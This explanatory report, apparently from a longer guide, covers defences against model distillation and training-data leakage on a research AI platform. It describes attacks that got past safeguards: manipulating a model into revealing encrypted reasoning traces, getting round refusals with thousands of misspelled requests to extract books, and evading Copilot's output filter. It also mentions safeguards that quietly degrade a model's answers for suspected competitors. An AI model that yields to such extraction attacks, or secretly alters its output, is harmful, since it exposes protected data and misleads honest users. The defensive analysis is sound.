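A university affiliation, even a real one, does not show what a user intends to do with a model's answers. Anthropic lists educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as the routes that distillers most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some published Chinese research deals with distilling models undetected, and that much of it comes from people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences or with links to the military and the defence industry.

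The example platform is unlikely to face a network of 20,000 false accounts, because it has only 500 users, who log in through their universities. A researcher who sells her access to a transfer station is more likely, as are a few colleagues who pool their allowances to train a model. The platform's quotas limit how much they can collect. The table compares its daily limit of 20,000 reply tokens per user with the approximate sizes of three public training sets, taken from the RLHF Book.

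| Training set | Tokens | Time for 10 users | Time for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023), early chat | 10 million | 50 days | 1 day |
| Tülu 3 (2024), general skills | 500 million | 7 years | 50 days |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025), reasoning | 10 billion | 137 years | 2.7 years |

Ten users could copy a narrow skill within a couple of months, but not the model's general reasoning. If the platform raised their quotas a hundredfold for a large experiment, they could in 500 days collect as much data as OpenThoughts 3 contains. Access to full log-probabilities would also let them learn more from each token.

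A search for unusually heavy users may miss the accounts used to copy a model. The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged about 670 exchanges each. At Lambert's lower figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is 6.7 million tokens per account, slightly less than an ordinary researcher on the example platform receives in a year.

Honest research can look much like an attempt to copy a model. Someone testing a model on a benchmark sends thousands of prompts built from one template, and a student who shares a login with her laboratory looks like part of a shared subscription. Many academics also generate training data with models they don't own and see nothing wrong with it. Lambert recalls that they used to worry about terms that forbid competing uses, but that no company took action against the smaller model builders. The platform should therefore state in its terms whether users may train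 models on the answers, and whether they may release those models.

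## Detecting and blunting unauthorised distillation

Terms that forbid training on a model's answers stop only the users who follow them. To hinder other users, a platform can change the model's answers, hide the reasoning behind them, or look for accounts that are collecting answers for training. These measures also affect honest users, who use the same API.

### Answers that teach less

Researchers have tried to alter a teacher model's text so that people can still use it but a student model learns less from it. The simplest method is to paraphrase every answer. Another method, poisoning, adds errors or odd phrasing. A platform can also shorten its answers, usually by leaving out the reasoning steps.

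A March 2026 test compared nine versions of these defences against a naive attacker, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the student. Paraphrasing barely hurt the student. Poisoning made its conversation less fluent but left its skill at specific tasks intact. Only removing the teacher's reasoning made a large difference, cutting the student's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. The student's code was as good as before, probably because a finished program shows how it works, while the bare answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how it was reached.

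Antidistillation sampling is a more precise kind of poisoning. The platform keeps a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's student and calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the stand-in's weights would most increase its errors on some task. For each possible next token t, it then computes

Δ(t) = [ln p(t; θ + εg) − ln p(t; θ)] / ε

where θ is the stand-in's weights, p(t; θ) is the probability it gives to t, and ε is a small number. If a step in the harmful direction makes t more likely, then training on t tends to push the weights in the harmful direction. The teacher therefore picks its tokens in proportion to

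q(t) · e^(λΔ(t))

where q(t) is the teacher's own probability and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "then" with probability 0.4, and Δ is −0.2 for "so" and 0.3 for "then". With λ = 2, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64. The method takes two extra runs of the stand-in for every token, and the stronger the poison, the worse the teacher's answers become.

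In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and six ways of copying a model. Antidistillation sampling had little effect on the simplest attack, which trains directly on the teacher's answers, but it weakened an attack that generates its own follow-up questions. DOGe had mixed results. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning reduced the copy's performance more consistently, but only modestly.

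The main comparisons used 1,000 queries per attack, so they provide little evidence about campaigns that use millions. Increasing the plain attack from 100 queries to 10,000 hardly changed the student model's accuracy, which suggests that its accuracy mostly reflected its earlier training.

### Reinforcement learning undoes the damage

Tests of these defences usually measure the student straight after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious attacker would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen student on answers poisoned by antidistillation sampling at three strengths. These strengths lowered the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%.

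Right after distillation, the poisoned students did worse than an unpoisoned one. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two weaker doses had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest dose did lasting damage, but it also left the teacher's answers of little use.

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that succeed, so it only works if the student model sometimes succeeds. If the student solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. If it solves the problem in only 0.05% of attempts, the chance is 3%. Distillation can raise the student's success rate on hard problems from the lower rate towards the higher one, and a flawed example may do this nearly as well as a good one.

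These experiments covered only mathematics and used student models of at most 3 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. But *The Distillation Game* (2026) also reports, from two mathematics tests, that students that adapt to a defence recover much more ability than passive tests suggest. It proposes a defence that mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student, and whose main advantage is that it costs less to run.

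Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject seems to work better. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly kept a rival from copying its skills in that area. This approach is practical only for subjects that few of a platform's honest users need.

The example platform should not alter its answers to hinder distillation. Even the mildest alteration in these experiments would have reduced the model's accuracy by a tenth for the platform's 500 researchers, and an attacker with enough computing power could largely undo the alteration.

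### Encrypted reasoning traces

Removing the reasoning trace was the most effective defence in the March test. The APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini use a milder version, returning the full answer but only a summary of the trace.

Some APIs also return the full trace, encrypted so that the user can't read it. On a long task, the model needs its earlier reasoning, so the user's software sends the encrypted trace back with the next request and the provider's server decrypts it.

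In August 2026 outside researchers told OpenAI they had found a way to recover such traces, and a large campaign had already done something similar. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully stopped the operation.

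OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the campaign, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence for this.

### OpenAI's repairs

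The attack worked because a trace from one conversation could be used in another. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' traces.

OpenAI also trained the model on previously successful attacks so that it would refuse requests for its reasoning. One classifier checks the input for such requests, and another checks the output for leaked reasoning. The second classifier also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

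OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes these measures and how well they worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's own tests.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

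At these rates, 16,000 attempts on reasoning from earlier requests would succeed about 8,600 times against the first version and 32 times against the second. The attackers were six AI models that adapted to what they saw and had only the information an outside user would have. However, OpenAI ran the test on its own product. The two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the results don't show which repair mattered most.

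Anthropic has made similar changes. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that API accounts created after 31 August can't edit the conversation history for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. This figure comes from real attacks on a live service, but it covers only the extraction Anthropic noticed.

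### What a student can learn from a summary

Protecting the trace matters only if a student would learn much more from it than from the summary. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks done by an Astra-class model. One copy learned from summaries and the other from exact traces, and both then had light reinforcement learning. The results below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), and cover two cybersecurity tests in which the students could use about 520,000 tokens.

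| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After distillation | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After distillation | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on exact traces scored higher than the one trained on summaries in every row. Reinforcement learning reduced the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8, but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. When the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Perhaps the exact traces had taught the other student to reason at length, which doesn't help when it has to stop early.

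Anthropic found a similar gap in programming. According to 许, a student model scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark after training on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 71.8% after training on summaries.

Javaheri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by adding a step. They had a weak model expand each summary and answer into a plausible full line of reasoning, then trained the student on that reasoning. The invented reasoning doesn't have to match the hidden trace, as long as it helps the student solve problems. After reinforcement learning, a student trained this way on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini did about as well as one trained on the real traces.

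The two results may not conflict. OpenAI trained its student model on the summaries as they were, so its experiment may underestimate what an attacker could achieve by expanding them first. But Javaheri and colleagues used only mathematics problems, where an attacker can rebuild the missing steps fairly easily. A long security task may include failed attempts and odd discoveries that a summary leaves out, and neither experiment tested expanded summaries on such tasks. For now, hiding the trace seems likely to make copying more expensive and to slow it down on the longest tasks, but not to prevent it.

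A research platform could show summaries by default and release full traces, under a separate quota, to named projects that need them. If the platform returns traces in encrypted form, it should tie each one to its conversation, as OpenAI's fix does. Keeping the traces on the server is the simplest option and avoids the problem, but it takes up storage.

### Checking identities and limiting volume

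Some patterns are visible only across many requests. A mathematician who asks for a proof and an attacker who collects proofs can send the same prompt, so the platform can't tell from one prompt who is copying the model.

The first step is to make accounts harder to create in bulk. Anthropic has tightened its checks on the types of account that distillers exploit most, and OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that connect other people directly to its models, which should hinder some resellers. The example platform's users already log in through their universities, so the platform mainly needs to know which group each person belongs to and what the project is.

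Quotas slow an attacker down even if the platform never identifies them. If the platform raises a quota for a large experiment, the increase should expire automatically when the experiment ends. Quotas also need to cover each research group as a whole, or ten colleagues could each collect a tenth of the data.

### Detectors that read a window of traffic

A traffic detector compares a batch of an account's recent prompts with ordinary ones. One common measure, maximum mean discrepancy, starts by giving each pair of prompts a similarity score between 0 and 1. It then computes

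D = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity among ordinary prompts) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. A batch of ordinary prompts gives D = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. Prompts written from a template might have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.35 to ordinary prompts, which gives D = 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.4. The platform raises an alarm when D is above a threshold.

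Liu and colleagues found that this detector and another, called SEAT, recognised an attack that generated prompts from templates and follow-up questions, but neither could reliably tell attacks that used natural-looking prompts from ordinary traffic. Such a detector would probably also flag honest benchmark runs, which are just as repetitive as the template attack.

Commercial providers therefore also look for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. When OpenAI decides that a cluster of accounts has broken its rules, it acts against the whole cluster. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that this affects thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts,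 some less than two hours after they began an attack.

To discourage repeated attempts, Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away.

On a research platform, links between accounts are weak evidence of unauthorised distillation, because ten people who use the same network, prompts and working hours may simply share an office.

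### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for 500 researchers

Suppose the example platform checks all 500 researchers' accounts once a week, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of honest users each time, or about five researchers a week. If the mistakes fall at random, each researcher has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), so about 200 of the 500 would be wrongly flagged at least once. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be random, because the same few people who run large benchmarks would be flagged repeatedly.

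Nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would also be innocent. If two of the 500 users are copying the model and the detector catches each with 90% probability, an average week produces 1.8 correct alarms and five false ones. A commercial service with a larger share of fraudulent accounts would get a higher ratio of correct to false alarms from the same detector.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the platform would wrongly flag one researcher every two weeks, or about 25 in a year. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.1% for its classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, but that rate is per request, whereas the weekly check's is per account. If a classifier wrongly blocks one honest request in 1,000, a researcher who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of being blocked at least once. A platform that suspended users after a single block would soon suspend most of its heavy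 users. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November post gives no false-alarm rate. This makes its low attack success rates harder to judge, because a classifier could achieve even lower ones by refusing every request.

The platform should therefore ask about flagged activity before penalising the account. Staff can read the project description, look at the account's prompts and ask the researcher what she is doing. A small team can manage five such conversations a week. The platform could also wait for two unusual weeks in a row, although that won't help people who run benchmarks every week.

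### Decoys and hidden marks

A decoy can provide stronger evidence of distillation than a traffic pattern can. The platform puts an invented fact, such as the name of a software function that doesn't exist, into its answers to a suspicious account. If another company's model later describes the same function, that model very probably learned the name from those answers, directly or through someone else's copy.

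Decoys can also help identify which account was used to copy the model. Nine decoys, each present or absent, allow 512 combinations, enough to give each of the 500 users a different one. A real scheme would need many more, because a student model won't learn every fact it sees, and several users could compare answers to find the decoys. Decoys don't help if the copier keeps the copied model private, because the platform can't question it.

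Other schemes hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Liu and colleagues tested three of these and found that the students often didn't inherit a detectable pattern. One detector frequently found no signal, and another's score sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The attacker can also rewrite the answers before training on them, but this makes the distillation less effective. When Liu and colleagues translated the answers into French and back, the students' accuracy fell from 56–60% to 49–51%. Paraphrasing with a specialised model reduced accuracy less, but the students sounded much less like the teacher.

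A separate method, which compares a suspect model's answers with the teacher's, didn't consistently rank copies above unrelated models, so its score alone isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Companies that compare what each has seen can piece together a campaign that runs through several services. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on preventing these attacks. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI advises other developers to agree on common enforcement standards with their partners, and to keep a record of successful attacks to use in testing every change to their defences.

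Sharing information about attacks matters more as the largest services improve their defences, because attackers can move to a provider with weaker protection. A research platform that hosts a strong model could be an attractive alternative. The platform can share technical details such as the addresses of known proxies, but it should be much more careful about naming researchers or sharing their prompts based on an alarm that is usually wrong.

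### The cost to honest users

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to supervise. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. He concedes that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign of trouble. A summary may leave out the step that would have warned the user.

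Tying traces to their conversations also causes problems for some ordinary software. Developers often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming a tool's output. With GPT-6.2, this makes the API discard the later reasoning, so the model must redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without rewriting it, and provides its own tool for shortening conversations. Neither helps a researcher who wants to change an early message and see how the model's later reasoning differs.

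Secretly altered answers are worse for science. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a 500-question benchmark right, but the platform flags a researcher's account and gives it poisoned answers that lower the score to 72%. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the researcher would take the eight-point drop for a real finding and might publish it. A decoy could get into the scientific literature the same way.

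Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's June announcement of safeguards that would quietly limit how well Claude Fable 5 worked for people developing competing models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said its interventions against distillation, by contrast, would be visible to the user. American security agencies recommend making targeted changes to a model's responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

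A research platform should refuse a suspicious request openly rather than secretly alter its output. The attacker will learn that the platform has noticed him, and he may change his method. But the platform exists to produce reliable research, and its users can't check for alterations they don't know about.

Wrongful bans do the most harm to people whose normal work resembles copying. Lambert writes in *The Distillation Panic* that Ai2, the research institute behind the Olmo models, distilled them from a mix of open and closed models. A doctoral student whose thesis is about a particular model can't switch to a similar service after losing an account, as a commercial customer usually can. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

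The platform can limit the harm to wrongly suspected users by reducing a suspect's quota while it investigates, instead of closing the account. An innocent user keeps her access and saved work, and a guilty user can collect little more in the meantime. The platform should also avoid suspending a whole research group because of one member, and assign any appeal to someone who did not impose the restriction.

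## Keeping training data from leaking through answers

Users can sometimes get a model to repeat passages from its training data, so a platform can leak that data even if nobody copies the weights or distils the model. The people described in those passages usually have no way of knowing this has happened.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Suppose a model's training data includes an HIV clinic's notes, and one begins "Maria Keller, seen 3 March, started dolutegravir" (an HIV drug). The model has memorised the note if, given "Maria Keller, seen 3 March", it assigns the rest an unusually high probability. Training-data extraction means getting the model to write out the rest. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training set, which can do harm even though it produces no new text. If an employer who knows only the date of Keller's appointment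 finds that her record was in the clinic's training set, that alone reveals her diagnosis.

A model can memorise much more than anyone can extract. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of 0.61, and the model will usually write it out when prompted. At 0.5 per token, the passage's probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, so an attacker would need about a million billion tries. But even 10⁻¹⁵ can be far higher than the probability the model would give to text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used similar text from outside the training set as a baseline. For books and the open model Llama 3.1 70B, it counted a 50-token passage as memorised once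 the passage's probability exceeded a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

The same comparison exposes false claims of extraction. When Cooper and colleagues prompted another open model, OLMo 2 32B, to continue Wikipedia passages, it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the passages in its training data. It did so about a quarter as often for passages outside its training data, because the wording was predictable. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

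### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and others extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted it with text from the internet, according to *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this early work extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages, some of them rare and sensitive.

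Two years later, Milad Nasr and others got past ChatGPT's training as a polite assistant by telling it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, which made it produce unrelated text from its training data. They didn't know what that data contained, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text OpenAI had probably used.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent them many versions of the request with random changes to spelling and capitals until one worked. The table shows the best run on the first Harry Potter novel.

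| Model | Versions of the request needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The shares include only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. As a control, the researchers tried the method on a novel that came out on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and it failed on every model. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking, and all four models are now well out of date.

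The example model may be just as exposed, because researchers have extracted the same novel in full from Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model. Tests that check only a model's most likely answer miss many passages that can be extracted. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, such a test found 7.24% of the passages, while a calculation from the model's probabilities found 20.91%, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

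Models leak much less training data when nobody is trying to extract it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted three open models with ordinary sentences that weren't in their training data. At most 3 answers in 10,000 consisted entirely of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 when the prompt was the opening of a training document. The example platform generates 10 million tokens a day, or about 39,000 answers of the length in that test, so at 3 in 10,000 it would send out about 12 such answers a day. With no prompt at all, the models usually copied about as much as under attack, but most of it was software licences, code and templates.

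### Telling whether a record was in the training set

A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, but also to clichés. To tell the two apart, the strongest membership inference attacks train many extra models, some with the record in question and some without, and check which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with up to a billion parameters each.

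AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Under normal training conditions, the best attack reached 0.699. Training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The study found no correlation between the records this attack identified and those a user could extract, so a platform that tests for only one kind of leak may miss the other.

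Few attackers can afford to train thousands of models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks that need less compute on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. One of the two best compares the model's log-probabilities with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. These attacks need log-probabilities or similar scores, which many research platforms return.

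Some earlier results looked far better because the test was flawed. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from after 2023 as outside records. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that a method that never queried the model could identify 94.7% of the training records with 5% false alarms, presumably by using differences between old and new articles. Membership inference is still a weak attack on a single record among trillions of tokens, but a small set that the model is trained on several times is at more risk.

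### What makes a passage likely to leak

Repeating text in the training data has a large effect on memorisation, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Larger models also memorise more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, prompted two versions of Meditron, a medical model, with 50 tokens from clinical guidelines in its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version copied at least 30 consecutive tokens in 10.5% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 21.8%.

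Fine-tuning on a small private set adds to the risk, because the model usually trains on every record several times. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals to suggest diagnoses. Before fine-tuning, one model never copied 30 consecutive tokens from a record when given its first 50. Afterwards it did so for 4.6% of records, and for 30.5% when given the first 500. Stopping before overfitting doesn't solve this, because memorisation had already climbed by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

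Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages of more than 460 words from books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the summaries may have revealed some of the wording. But Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, and notes that an earlier experiment recovered *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A platform that lets users fine-tune the owner's model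 therefore gives them a way to extract text from the owner's original training data, even if their own examples are harmless.

### Removing duplicates

Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting repeated text before training. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found a smaller effect. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deleting repeats cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed some copies that differed slightly.

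Repeating a passage in training data with small changes exposes it to attack almost as much as repeating it exactly. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token passages into a set of books, fine-tuned a model on the books and then ran a membership attack. Ten exact copies of a passage gave an AUC of 0.90, ten copies with four tokens changed in each gave 0.87, and a single copy gave 0.59. Common deduplication software deletes exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so it misses copies of these passages with four evenly spaced changes.

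Removing duplicates takes few resources and is worth doing, but it doesn't protect a passage that the model memorised from one copy. Only the owner can clean the original training data, though the platform can clean what its users upload for fine-tuning.

### Output filters and refusals

An output filter compares each answer with the training text and blocks matches. One design records short token sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a sequence is probably in the set without storing the text itself. When the model produces a match, the server picks different tokens until the match disappears.

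The filter catches accidental copying but fails against users who know about it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that an attacker can ask for the answer in lower case so that it no longer matches the training text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a test on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter of this kind. Prompts that changed the code's style, for instance by renaming variables, made Copilot write out memorised code that the filter let through.

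A filter that blocks exact matches to the training data can also make membership inference easy. A user can paste in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. If the platform blocks the reply, the passage was almost certainly in the training data. This hardly matters for public web text, but a platform shouldn't let outsiders query a filter that checks replies against patient records.

Training the model to refuse leaves the memorised text in the weights and only makes it harder to get out. In the book experiment, refusals did poorly against attackers who kept changing the request. If one garbled version in 250 works, an attacker who tries 1,000 has a 98% chance of success. GPT-4.1 did better because it refused again at the end of the first chapter. A platform can add some protection by monitoring its logs, where hundreds of misspelled versions of one request are easy to spot.

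### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If some pattern in the model's answers would appear 1% of the time without Keller's record, it can appear at most 7.4% of the time with it. An attacker who started out 50% sure that her record was in the data could end up at most 88% sure. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000 and the attacker could become 99.97% sure, so the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless, though a real attack may be much less accurate than this limit.

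To get this guarantee, developers usually compute a separate gradient for each example in a training batch, shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and add random noise to the sum. The shrinking limits how far any single example can move the weights, and the noise hides most of what that example contributed. Unlike the other defences, this one comes with a proof, so it holds against adaptive attackers too, as long as the developers implemented it correctly.

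Differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. The scores below come from *VaultGemma* (2025).

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, completing a description | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
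| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers found no memorised passages when they tested about a million samples of the training data. However, the privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Some documents appeared up to seven times, so ε for those documents could add up to 14, which would allow their presence in the training data to change the probability of an output by a factor of over a million.

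Private fine-tuning is cheaper, but it can fail to teach the model what the user wanted. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia, including 124 articles on AI topics that were mostly too recent for it to know. They asked it to write those articles and checked its claims. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

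Private fine-tuning appears less damaging by other measures, such as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical conversations lowered perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0, while private fine-tuning lowered it to between 24.3 and 25.3, preserving roughly 70% to 75% of the improvement. But Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones and still got more facts wrong. A hospital should therefore test a private model on the facts it needs.

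Developers can also use a private model to write artificial records and train on those instead. In one *SynBench* (2025) comparison, a medical classifier scored 67.6 when trained on real text, 61.4 on artificial text made without privacy, and 22 to 26 on artificial text made with ε between 0.5 and 4. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) got its best results by training a larger private model and distilling it into a smaller one. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared differential privacy with three other defences in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. Differential privacy sharply reduced leaks in some settings but could make training unstable. Methods applied after training gave more consistent results, but they don't come with a proof of privacy.

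### Keeping the training files off the serving machines

A model leaks only part of its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The training files contain all the data, and an intruder who finds them doesn't need to extract it through prompts. The inference server never reads these files, so there's no reason to store them on it.

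An egress limit won't protect clinical notes either. Ten thousand notes of about 2,600 tokens each take up roughly 106 MB. The example platform has 40 MB a day of spare capacity, so a thief could copy them all in under three days, compared with more than nine years for the weights.

When users fine-tune the model, the platform has to hold their files for a while. It should keep them on a separate training machine that no other user can reach, then delete them along with any temporary copies and backups. If the platform uses an output filter, it can store the filter's table on another machine.

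The result of the fine-tuning is confidential too. With LoRA, whatever the model memorises from the new data ends up in the adapter, the small set of corrections to the original weights. The platform should therefore treat the adapter like the records and load it only for people who may read them. It shouldn't train one adapter on several groups' data, because any group could then extract the others' text. The logs need the same protection, since they'll contain any training text the model repeats.

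### A hospital's notes on the example platform

A hospital wants to fine-tune the example model on its clinical notes so that it can summarise long records. Forty of the platform's 500 users work at the hospital, and the others want to use the fine-tuned model in their own research.

The closest evidence comes from Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much information they gave it about each one. The table shows how well the model's output separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

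| What the attacker knows | HIV | Abortion | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
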